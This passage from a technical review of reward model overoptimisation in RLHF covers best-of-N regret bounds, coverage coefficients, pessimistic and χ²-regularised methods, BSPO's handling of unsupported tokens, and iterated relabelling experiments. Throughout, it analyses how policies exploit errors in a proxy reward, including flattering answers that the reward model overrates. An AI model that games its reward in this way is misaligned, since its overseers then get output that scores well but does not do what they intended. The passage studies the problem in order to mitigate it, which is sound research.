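| 16 | 1.8 nats | 8.3 | 0.29 |
| 200 | 4.3 nats | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 nats | 500 | 2.24 |

Best-of-N can only return responses that π_ref could write, so support is never absent, but it can become too thin for the bound to be useful. At N = 16, the average error is at most 0.29. From about N = 200, the bound is at least as large as the reward scale, so we learn nothing from it. A better reward model keeps the bound useful at larger N. If ε were 0.01, the bound at N = 1,000 would be 0.22. Halving ε allows roughly four times as many draws for the same bound.

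### What any method can guarantee

Several of the same researchers later asked how well any method could do with an imperfect reward model. In Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, a method may draw as many responses from π_ref as it likes and see their scores and probabilities. The researchers measure its regret, which is how far its true reward falls short of that of some better policy π*. They prove that for any method, and any C of at least 16 that some policy can reach, there is a case in which π* has a coverage coefficient of at most C and the regret is at least

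¼ · √(C·ε²)

A simple case shows why more computation doesn't help. Suppose that π_ref's responses fall into 25 equally likely groups and that the reward model gives them all the same score. One group's true reward is 0.5 higher than the rest, so ε² is 0.25/25 = 0.01. A policy that produces only responses from that group has a C of 25 and gains the extra 0.5. A method can't identify the group from the scores, so it has to guess and gains only 0.02 on average. Its regret is 0.48, close to √(25 × 0.01) = 0.5. Being more cautious wouldn't recover this loss, because it comes from the reward model underrating good responses.

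For best-of-N, Huang and colleagues prove that regret is at most a constant times

R·C·log(R/ε)/N + √(N·ε²)

where R is the highest possible reward and C again belongs to π*. The first term shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a response as good as those π* writes. The second term grows because more draws are also more likely to include a response that the reward model badly overrates. The bound therefore has the same shape as the overoptimisation curve, and the researchers construct cases in which the second term is unavoidable.

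Even with the best choice of N, the worst-case regret of best-of-N falls only as ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, so making the error a thousand times smaller makes the regret only a hundred times smaller. Best-of-N is nearly optimal if the density ratio of π* is about the same for all its responses, but not if a few responses have much higher ratios than the average.

The method that Huang and colleagues propose samples approximately from the χ²-regularised policy, without retraining the language model:

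1. Draw N responses from π_ref and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) over the N responses equals 1.
3. Give each response the weight w = max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β), so that any response scoring below λ gets zero.
4. Go through the responses in order, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (R − λ)/β is the largest weight possible.
5. Return the first response accepted. If there is none, return one more draw from π_ref.

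Suppose four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. Best-of-4 always returns the first. With β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.55, so the first response gets seven times the weight of the second and the others get none. With β = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.05, and the first response gets 42.5% of the total weight. So a response with an unusually high score is more likely to be chosen, but it isn't chosen every time it appears.

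Once N is large enough, the regret of this method is at most a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from too little. Setting β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the total then matches the lower bound up to a constant. N no longer appears in the bound, so drawing more responses cannot weaken the guarantee. Huang and colleagues add that actual performance may still decline as N grows if it started out better than guaranteed. The ideal β depends on C and ε, which developers seldom know, so in practice they have to tune β.

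### Results on school mathematics

Huang and colleagues tested the method on several benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem with each of four language models, and repeatedly drew samples of 8,192 answers. The true reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. These are the relative changes in accuracy, compared with a single answer from the same language model, for the smallest and largest of their four reward models:

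| Language model | Smallest: best-of-N | Smallest: χ² method | Largest: best-of-N | Largest: χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 made every language model less accurate than no selection, while the χ² method never did. With the largest, best-of-8,192 did better than the χ² method in all four cases, although only the gap for Mistral-7B is clearly larger than the statistical noise. The coverage coefficient C of best-of-8,192 was about 4,100 with both reward models, yet the optimisation was harmful with one and highly beneficial with the other, so C alone doesn't predict the outcome.

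The comparison also favours the χ² method, because the researchers reported its results for the best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They found that best-of-N does about as well when N is well chosen, which they attribute to the yes-or-no reward. The ideal policy for such a problem writes all the correct answers in the same proportions as π_ref, so they all have the same density ratio, and best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. They expect a larger difference on tasks with finer grades of quality, such as judging whole proofs, but did not test this.

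### When the labelled responses came from other models

All these results measure ε on responses from π_ref. That is reasonable if the labelled responses also came from π_ref, but they often come from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4.

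If a developer measures the error on the labelled responses, q is the behaviour distribution μ, and the density ratio in C is π/μ. For best-of-N, this ratio can exceed N. It can be large even before any optimisation. Suppose π_ref produces one response 20% of the time and μ produces it 0.01% of the time. That response alone adds 0.2²/0.0001 = 400 to the coverage coefficient of π_ref itself. The KL divergence from π_ref is zero, but the average error could already be 20 times ε. If μ never produces the response, C is infinite.

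Developers could avoid the problem by having people judge a fresh sample of responses from π_ref and measuring the error there. The earlier results would then hold, including the limit of N on the density ratio. Developers could also calculate C against μ, but they would need the probability that μ gives each response. Companies that sell access to their models usually don't reveal these probabilities, and nobody can calculate them for answers that people wrote.

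### Overlap for one good policy

Uniform overlap corresponds to a small C for every policy the learner might choose, a condition theorists call all-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from logged data, explains how a learner that uses pessimism needs only single-policy coverage, which requires the data to cover just one good policy.

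Suppose we estimate the value of action A as 0.70, give or take 0.05, and that of action B as 0.90, give or take 0.40. A learner that compares only the estimates chooses B, which may be worth only 0.50. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends of the ranges, 0.65 and 0.50, and chooses A. If A is the better action, the pessimistic learner can't choose an action much worse than A, however poorly we estimated B.

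Jin and colleagues turn this into a theorem about policies. Their learner chooses the policy π̂ with the highest value of V̂(π) − R(π), where V̂(π) is the estimated value of a policy and R(π) is a margin of error. The margins must be wide enough that, with high probability, V̂(π) is within R(π) of the true value V(π) for all policies at once. If π* is the best policy, then

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − R(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − R(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2R(π*)

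The first and last steps follow from the margins of error, and the middle step holds because the learner selected π̂ over π*. The loss is therefore at most 2R(π*), a bound that does not depend on the margins for any other policy.

With T records, the resulting loss is of order √(d/(p·T)), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how rich the class of policies is and p is the lowest propensity of any action that π* would choose. For a learner without pessimism, the corresponding bound uses the lowest propensity of any action instead. If the best actions always have a propensity of at least 0.5 but some bad ones have a propensity of 0.001, the pessimistic guarantee is about 22 times tighter. Jin and colleagues also prove that no method can have a worst-case loss below 0.12·√(d/(p·T)), so the dependence on p is unavoidable.

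The guarantee applies to comparisons with any policy in the class, so the data need not cover the best policy well. The learner does almost as well as the best policy that the data does cover well, and if that policy is near-optimal, the learned policy will be too.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and a known behaviour policy. In RLHF, researchers can usually meet the first condition by restricting rewards to a fixed range. They often cannot meet the second when labelled responses come from people or other companies' models. The missing propensities are hardest to estimate for rare actions, where they matter most, because those actions have few records. Jin and colleagues leave this problem open, noting that the standard methods for handling errors in estimated propensities assume uniform overlap.

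Even a developer who knows the propensities can't apply the method directly to whole responses, because dividing by probabilities as small as 10^−30 would make the margin of error enormous. Pessimistic methods for language models therefore estimate uncertainty through a reward model or a policy, which shares information between similar texts.

### Pessimism in preference learning

The most direct approach lowers each response's score according to its uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives how large the reduction should be. If our uncertainty about a reward follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the policy should optimise

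m − σ²/(2β)

where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty. With β = 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 costs a response 0.01 points and a standard deviation of 2 costs it 4 points. In the three-response example, the latter would turn response 3's score of 3 into −1, and the policy would avoid it. Several existing ways of combining the scores of multiple reward models turn out to be approximations or limiting cases of the same formula.

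*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) applies pessimism to best-of-N by returning the candidate whose reward has the highest lower confidence bound. Its guarantee requires the data to cover only the responses the best policy would write. *From Curiosity to Caution* penalises unfamiliar responses, measuring unfamiliarity by how badly one network predicts another's output for the response. Its proof covers an idealised case with linear rewards and normally distributed features. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* combines a pessimistic policy with a method for choosing which comparisons to label and who should label them. If the reward is linear in known features, the loss falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of labels.

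Another approach is to consider every reward model that fits the comparisons reasonably well and optimise the policy against the least favourable one. Liu, Lu and colleagues show in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that, under certain conditions, this amounts to adding a term to the DPO loss that makes the policy imitate well-covered responses, such as the ones labellers preferred. But Huang and colleagues (2024) prove that the single-policy guarantee for this combined loss can fail unless the class of policies is convex, a condition that language models don't meet.

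Two papers develop the worst-case idea further. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) repeats the procedure in rounds, each maximising the worst-case improvement over the previous round's policy. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) relates a penalty in its RLHF method to the same worst-case optimisation, again for rewards that are linear in a set of features.

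The 2024 paper's method, χPO, changes one line of DPO to combine the χ² and KL penalties. It has a single-policy guarantee for general classes of policies, but the proof assumes that π_ref generated the labelled responses. Barla and colleagues drop that assumption with PEPO, which splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. A response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of these policies gives it, after an adjustment for each prompt. If only one policy gives a strange response high probability, perhaps because of a single unlucky label, the others keep its final probability low.

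PEPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover the best policy, and the method can be run without knowing μ. However, the proof treats every response as a separate item, and the amount of data it requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. There are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens, so the guarantee is of no practical use for language models. Barla and colleagues regard extending it to general classes of policies as the most important open question.

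The evidence that PEPO works on text is therefore experimental. When Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At their best epochs, the methods had these win rates:

| Initial model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
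| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO and the imitation method lose their guarantees in this setting because other models generated the data. However, splitting the data into too many parts left each policy with too few comparisons to learn from, and performance declined on two of the models.

### How loose the bounds are

Most of these guarantees hold only up to constants that the proofs leave unspecified, and where the constants are explicit, they can be large. For example, with five actions, a policy class of dimension 10, and a behaviour policy that takes the best action half the time, Jin and colleagues' theorem bounds the loss at about 4.6 for 10,000 records and 95% confidence, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take more than 30 million records. In practice, Jin and colleagues suggest choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. The theorems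 are more useful for showing which kind of coverage matters than for calculating how far a particular policy can safely be optimised.

C can also be huge when the average error is small. Suppose a policy behaves like π_ref 99% of the time and, the other 1% of the time, writes a response that π_ref produces once in a billion times. Its C is about 100,000, so with ε = 0.1 the bound allows an average error of 32. But if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unusual response can add at most 0.01 to the average error, and the remaining responses add at most about 0.1.

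Harmless changes of wording have a similar effect. The policy described earlier that turned 500 even choices between words into 60–40 choices has a C of about 300 million. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using a different coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all reward models in their class, of a model's average error on π's responses to its root-mean-square error on the labelled pairs. If no model in the class scores "large" differently from "big", preferring one word to the other doesn't raise the coefficient. This is close to latent positivity, but it assumes the class contains the true reward model.

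Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, use the same kind of coefficient and provide a striking example of a distant policy that works well. They trained a reward model to give low scores to the responses that best-of-64 selected with it, while still fitting the human comparisons. They then optimised 1-billion-parameter policies to summarise texts, with and without a KL penalty, and had another language model compare the results with human-written summaries:

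| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from π_ref | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

Since C is at least e^KL, the last policy has a coverage coefficient above 10^49 if KL is in nats. No bound based on density ratios could have guaranteed good performance from it, yet it had the highest win rate of the four. Its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, so pessimism did not clearly produce better summaries here. But without the penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed and the one trained on the pessimistic model did not, even though both had moved extremely far from π_ref.

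## Experiments on reward models outside their data

If poor overlap causes overoptimisation, experiments should bear out these predictions:

- Reward models rank responses less accurately where the labelled data give little support.
- Poorly supported responses become more common as optimisation proceeds.
- A policy that keeps to well-supported responses doesn't lose true reward.
- Labels on the policy's own responses make the reward model accurate again.

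Gao and colleagues' curves can't settle any of this, because they don't measure support in the labelled data. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of support and used it to test everything on the list except the effect of new labels.

### Marking tokens as supported or unsupported

Dai and colleagues trained a gold model from Llama3-8B on 57,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and used it to relabel 30,000 pairs. They fitted proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters to the new labels, then optimised Alpaca-7B against each proxy. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of models, so μ differed from π_ref before optimisation began.

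Each proxy had two outputs. One was the usual score. The other was the output layer of the original language model, which the researchers kept and trained to predict the next token of the labelled responses. The full loss was

ranking loss − 0.01 · E[log μ̂(next token | prompt and text so far)]

where μ̂ is the proxy's estimate of how often the labelled responses would continue with that token. Adding this output hardly changed how accurately the proxies ranked responses.

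The paper defines a token as unsupported if its probability under μ̂ is zero, and a response as unsupported if it contains at least one such token. Since a softmax never gives exact zeros, the researchers used a cutoff of 0.0001. The tokens they call unsupported therefore have low but nonzero probability under μ̂.

This measure only partly matches the idea of latent positivity. Because μ̂ comes from a pretrained language model, it can give a fluent continuation a fairly high probability even if nothing like it appears in the labelled data. A flattering answer made of common phrases would count as supported even if labellers had never compared flattery with candour, while an accurate answer might not count as supported if it mentioned an obscure surname.

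The measure also depends on response length. If one token in a thousand falls below the cutoff in ordinary text, a 100-token response would have a 10% chance of counting as unsupported, and a 500-token response would have a 39% chance.

### Accuracy on supported and unsupported responses

The researchers collected the responses that the policy wrote during ordinary PPO training and paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt. They then checked whether the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response. They did this for three training runs that differed only in their random seeds:

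| Run | Accuracy, supported | Accuracy, unsupported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 points |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 points |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 points |

The paper's main text reports only the first run, which has the widest gap; the average gap is about 14 points. Accuracy on supported responses was close to the proxy's accuracy on held-out labelled pairs, while accuracy on unsupported responses was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

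Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on. The number of unsupported tokens per response rose sharply in the methods that overoptimised, around when the gold reward began to fall.

Both results fit the positivity account, but timing could explain much of the gap in accuracy. Unsupported responses come disproportionately from late in training, when the proxy may be less accurate for other reasons. Suppose the proxy judges 80% of early responses and 55% of late ones correctly, whether or not they are supported. If 84% of supported responses and 12% of unsupported ones are early, its accuracy is 76% on supported responses and 58% on unsupported ones, almost exactly as in the first run. Stone size confounded the comparison in the kidney-stone data in the same way.

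Accuracy is likely to be lower late in training because PPO pushes the proxy's score up. After enough updates, the proxy should prefer nearly every new response to the initial policy's response. Its accuracy on these pairs is then the share of new responses that the gold model also prefers. An accuracy of 58% would mean that the gold model prefers the new response only 58% of the time. Any property that late responses tend to share, such as length, would appear to predict the proxy's errors.

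A fairer test would compare supported and unsupported responses from the same training step, with similar lengths and similar differences in gold score. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment with correlated qualities involved no policy optimisation, so it avoids the timing problem, and its reward models still lost accuracy on rare combinations. The direction of the effect therefore seems right, but the 18-point gap probably overstates its size.

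A reward model's accuracy doesn't always fall when the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports on a language-model judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 25,600 answers in each training run, and the researchers checked them all against an answer key. The judge's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. It also scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, though nobody had calibrated it on this policy's answers. Perhaps the features that make an answer correct stayed recognisable while the wording changed, in which case latent positivity held. But 100 steps may be too few to expose the judge's weaknesses, and questions with an answer key leave less room for appealing but bad answers than open-ended requests do.

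### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

Stronger evidence comes from intervening on support. In PPO, a second network called the critic predicts the final score from the text so far. If a token makes the critic's prediction rise, training makes that token more likely, and if the prediction falls, training makes it less likely. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), the method that Dai and colleagues propose, changes what the critic learns to predict after each token:

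- If μ̂ gave the token a probability above 0.0001, the target is the usual one.
- Otherwise, the target is a fixed minimum, which was −15 in the main experiments.

The minimum has to be lower than any score a response could earn, so that the policy learns to avoid an unsupported token at the point of writing it, whatever the finished response would have scored. Sachdeva and colleagues' conservative extrapolation similarly assigns the lowest possible reward to actions missing from a log.

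Supported tokens can lose value at first, because the policy may generate an unsupported one later. Once the policy stops generating unsupported tokens, the critic's targets for supported tokens are the same as in ordinary PPO. Methods that penalise a whole response for being uncertain or far from π_ref also lower the reward for responses that the reward model scores accurately.

Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and exact updates, BSPO improves the policy, as measured by the reward model, at every step until it reaches the best one that writes only supported tokens. The theorem doesn't rule out a fall in true reward, because the reward model can be wrong about supported responses too. In the experiment above, it misjudged about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses.

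The researchers compared BSPO with five alternatives:

- Plain PPO had no penalty.
- KL-penalised PPO added the usual penalty.
- Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near a ceiling. To set the ceiling, the researchers ran plain PPO several times, noted the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaked, and took the lowest value.
- A worst-case ensemble used the lowest score from four reward models.
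- An uncertainty-weighted ensemble used the average of four scores, minus a penalty for disagreement.

BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxy sizes, and its gold reward rose along with the proxy reward. Most of the alternatives overoptimised. Constrained PPO held the proxy reward near the ceiling, but the gold reward kept changing, so a safe proxy score in one run did not guarantee a good policy in another. The ensembles may have failed because models trained on the same data can all overrate the same unfamiliar response.

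BSPO kept its advantage under two changes to the training data. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the labels, every method earned less gold reward, but BSPO still avoided overoptimisation. With 20,000 relabelled pairs from a different dataset, AlpacaFarm, the proxy was less accurate, and both PPO and the worst-case ensemble overoptimised sooner, while BSPO continued to improve.

BSPO also did better than methods that learn directly from preference comparisons. Against BSPO, DPO won 26% of the time, and Liu and colleagues' version of DPO with an imitation term won 30%. Both beat plain PPO more than 60% of the time. BSPO can explore new responses and DPO can't, so BSPO's lead over DPO isn't all due to better support.

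### A judge other than the gold model

Experiments with a gold model are cleaner than real projects, because its labels are perfectly consistent and match the true reward by definition.

To get closer to real conditions, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback's original labels and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies' responses. They tested each policy halfway through training and at the end. The proxy reward rose under all three methods:

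| Method | Win rate against initial policy, 79 steps | Win rate against initial policy, 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Dai and colleagues call PPO's decline severe, though it was only four percentage points. BSPO's lead is more convincing, because it grew between the two checkpoints and BSPO's final policy beat PPO's 63% of the time. This shows that BSPO's advantage doesn't depend on one particular judge, but GPT-4o is also a model, so the result doesn't show that people would agree.

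### Safe at a greater distance from the starting policy

The researchers also ran PPO with several strengths of KL penalty and plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from π_ref. With the penalty alone, the gold reward rose reliably only while the policy stayed close to π_ref. BSPO's gold reward kept rising well past the divergence at which the KL-penalised policies began to deteriorate.

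BSPO did not fail at those distances, as it should have if distance from π_ref made a reward model unreliable. The positivity account predicts the difference, because the reward model learned from μ, and a policy can move away from π_ref while moving towards μ. Suppose that π_ref writes careful step-by-step answers 1% of the time, and that half of the labelled responses are step-by-step answers like these. If optimisation raises the policy's share to 90%, its KL divergence from π_ref rises from 0 to 3.8 nats, while its divergence from μ falls from 0.64 to 0.37 nats. A strong penalty on KL divergence from π_ref would have prevented this change, even though the data support it well.

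Rashidinejad and Tian describe the opposite case, where a response is common under π_ref but rare in the labelled data. A KL penalty also fails here. Changing the penalty's strength can't solve both problems, because the penalty measures distance from π_ref rather than from the distribution of the labelled data.

BSPO's pseudo-code also keeps a KL penalty, so the method combines that penalty with its treatment of unsupported tokens. Dai and colleagues say that they kept the comparison with the KL penalty fair. The extra distance that BSPO covered safely must still come from its treatment of unsupported tokens, since a KL penalty can only limit how far a policy moves.

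It is less clear why penalising those tokens works. The researchers propose that BSPO keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate, but it may simply keep the text fluent. Text full of improbable tokens is usually bad, so penalising them could raise the gold reward even if the reward model were equally accurate everywhere. One could test this by replacing μ̂ with a language model that had never seen the labelled responses. If the method worked as well as before, the labelled data's support would not be the reason.

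Length is a third possible explanation. Plain PPO and the uncertainty-weighted ensemble produced responses close to the maximum length, while BSPO's were of moderate length. Each additional token can incur the penalty, so BSPO discourages long responses as a side effect. If the proxies overrated length, as reward models often do, BSPO's shorter responses could account for part of the gain. This explanation would still be compatible with the positivity account if the labelled data contained few responses close to the maximum length.

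### How much depends on the cutoff

The researchers repeated the BSPO experiment with cutoffs from 0.001 down to 0.0000001. The three middle values, from 0.0001 to 0.000001, prevented overoptimisation and led to similar policies. The gold reward improved more slowly at both extremes. With a cutoff of 0.001, BSPO probably penalised some ordinary tokens, and with 0.0000001 it probably missed some unusual ones. With rewards no lower than −10, minimum values of −10, −15, −20 and −25 also gave similar results.

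The method works over a hundredfold range of cutoffs, but the sweep covers only the training curves. It doesn't cover the accuracies of 76% and 58%, which could change considerably with the cutoff. A higher cutoff moves responses with one mildly unusual token into the unsupported group, which would probably raise that group's accuracy.

### Improvement without new labels

If missing comparisons are the problem, supplying them should help. Many methods described as online or iterative train on responses newly generated by the current policy, but they often label those responses with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. These labels add no new information about people's judgements.

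*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports a controlled comparison of ordinary and online DPO for summarisation. The researchers used the same fixed set of comparisons to train policies with DPO and to fit a reward model. For online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with that reward model and trained on the best and worst. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, online DPO beat human-written summaries 56.1% of the time, against 49.7% for ordinary DPO and 52.2% after a second pass over the original comparisons. Online training helped without any new labels, so a gain from it is not evidence that the reward model has been corrected. The paper's preferred explanation is that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one.

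*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model itself on the policy's responses, again without new labels. One of its baselines pairs the reward model's highest-scored and lowest-scored responses and trains the reward model to prefer the first. This can't correct an overrated response, because it turns the scoring error into new preference data.

A different approach is to give more weight to the old comparisons that resemble what the policy now writes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the observation that a reward model usually can't represent the true reward exactly. The version that best fits π_ref's responses then differs from the version that best fits π's, even with unlimited data. They multiply each comparison's loss by

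w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π_ref(y_w|x) · π_ref(y_l|x)]

which turns an average over pairs from π_ref into an average over pairs from π. This is inverse propensity weighting applied to the training of the reward model, and it requires that π_ref wrote the labelled responses. In a toy problem where each action was a point on a plane, it worked very well. The reward model lost accuracy as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Retraining with the weights restored accuracy near the current policy, and after three rounds the policy was close to optimal.

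For text, the weights are far too variable to use directly, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them by capping the ratio at 10 and raising it to the power 0.001. No response pair can then have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that has become a billion times less likely under the current policy still has a weight of 0.98. The retrained reward model therefore has almost the same training objective as before.

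Performance still improved. In one set of runs, a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate against reference summaries rose from 59.6% with ordinary PPO to 71.7% with three rounds of the full method. Measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one, without changing the reward model, raised it to 67.5%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move further. Some of the rest may have come simply from retraining the reward model, since a new one won't have exactly the errors that the policy had learned to exploit. No ablation tested this by retraining without weights.

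### New labels on the policy's own responses

The most direct evidence from human labels is still Anthropic's equal-sized comparison, in which crowdworkers preferred the policy whose training data included responses from optimised policies. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the process in more detail with a gold model. They repeated the following steps four times:

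1. The latest policy writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions.
2. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labels the pairs.
3. A new reward model, with 70 million parameters in the main experiments, learns from the labels.
4. PPO optimises a policy of 410 million parameters against the new reward model.

In the most informative comparison, the policy restarted from the same initial model in every round, and the researchers varied only the labels used to train the reward model: the newest set, a sample of the same size drawn from all the sets, or all the sets together. They ran most versions with eight random seeds and the newest-set version with four.

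In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and ended below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero at those distances with all three choices of data. The reward model trained only on the newest set had no more comparisons than the first-round model and started from the same network, so the improvement came from the distribution of the labelled responses, as the positivity account predicts.

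Using all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Most of that advantage seems to come from having four times as many comparisons, rather than from covering the responses that a policy writes both early and late in training. The mixed sample also covered both, and it did only slightly better than the newest set alone.

Wolf and colleagues rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance, then compared the two distributions using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy. They did not measure how often the reward model ranked pairs correctly. The discrepancy shrank over the rounds, but a small discrepancy does not guarantee correct rankings. If the scores were distributed symmetrically around their mean, a proxy that ranked every response backwards would have a discrepancy of zero. The higher gold scores are better evidence that the reward models had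 improved.

The experiment was also small. A thousand comparisons is about half the number that Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models needed to do much better than chance. A developer who already has hundreds of thousands of varied comparisons may gain much less from another round.

### How long the gains last

For most versions of the procedure, improvement slowed after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the proxy and gold distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, though more slowly in later rounds than in the first. Ackermann and colleagues used no new labels and saw a similar levelling off, with win rates of 68.6%, 71.7%, 74.4% and 74.9% after two, three, four and five rounds.

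Each new reward model leads to a new policy, which may write responses that the latest labels don't cover. Suppose a prompt has ten overrated responses and each round's policy writes only the one with the highest score. Labelling that response corrects its score, and the next policy writes another of the ten. Correcting all ten scores takes ten rounds, although a more varied policy would expose several overrated responses at once.

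Wolf and colleagues connect this to performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they are later used on. In this theory, a reward model is stable if optimising a policy against it, labelling the policy's responses and retraining produces the same reward model. Repeated retraining is guaranteed to converge on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's responses. PPO generally doesn't satisfy that condition, because a small change in scores can make a quite different response the highest-scoring one.

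Very frequent labelling doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a system that alternates between updating its reward model and its policy. For each batch of 64 prompts, it samples 16 responses per prompt, chooses four pairs according to their estimated rewards and obtains simulated preferences for them. According to the paper, earlier online algorithms eventually collapse despite receiving new preferences. The new system avoids this with an adjustment that the paper calls an "affirmative nudge".

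A better reward model may also fail to repair a policy that has already overoptimised. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the previous round's policy instead of restarting from the original model, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then its responses had become so uniform that PPO had few alternatives to reinforce. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting point and its final policy led to steady improvement on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most did not recover. Restarting from the original model was the most reliable choice, though it discarded whatever the policy had learned.

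## Overoptimisation where the data are plentiful

Poor support may explain the overoptimisation that remained after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds of fresh labels. But a reward model can also be wrong about responses that labellers have compared thousands of times, and optimising against it then does harm even when overlap is good.

### Splitting the reward error

Suppose we choose a cutoff for how much data a response needs to count as well supported, and call the set of such responses S. The average error on the responses that π writes is then

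E_π[r̂ − r*] = π(S) · E_π[r̂ − r* | S] + (1 − π(S)) · E_π[r̂ − r* | not S]

where π(S) is the share of π's responses that fall in S. We measure both rewards from π_ref's average for the same prompt, because adding a constant to every score makes no difference.

Positivity failure can explain only the last term. If 80% of a policy's responses are well supported and overrated by an average of 0.5, and the other 20% are overrated by an average of 1.5, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.3. More than half of the inflation comes from well-supported responses, even though the average error on the others is three times as large. The term for S can matter in practice, since Dai and colleagues' proxy was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs with supported responses.

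We can divide the error within S again. Let r_μ be the reward that fitting would arrive at with unlimited comparisons drawn from μ. Then

r̂ − r* = (r̂ − r_μ) + (r_μ − r*)

More data of the same kind shrinks the first bracket and leaves the second unchanged. Lambert's lecture credits John Schulman with a similar division into approximation error (the reward model can't fit people's preferences exactly), estimation error (it overfits its training set) and optimisation error (the policy trains too hard against the reward model). That division doesn't include the error that arises when labellers prefer the wrong thing.

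We can separate the possible causes by asking what new data would do to the error:

| Cause | More comparisons drawn from μ | Comparisons of π's responses by the same people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Error shrinks | Error shrinks |
| Thin support | Error shrinks slowly | Error shrinks quickly |
| Absent support | No change | Error shrinks |
| Raters who prefer the wrong thing | No change | No change |
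| Confounding between who asks and who judges | No change | No change |
| Misspecified preference model | No change | Error changes, and may shrink near π |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's labels match the true reward by definition. Their curves therefore show that overoptimisation can happen without rater bias or confounding, but they do not measure how much overoptimisation these cause in real projects.

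### Noise and exaggerated scores

Noise is the mildest of these problems when labels are plentiful. Selection still favours responses that the reward model scores too high, but the scoring errors shrink as comparisons accumulate. Gui and colleagues showed that in best-of-N, normally distributed errors that are independent of quality inflate the score without lowering the true reward.

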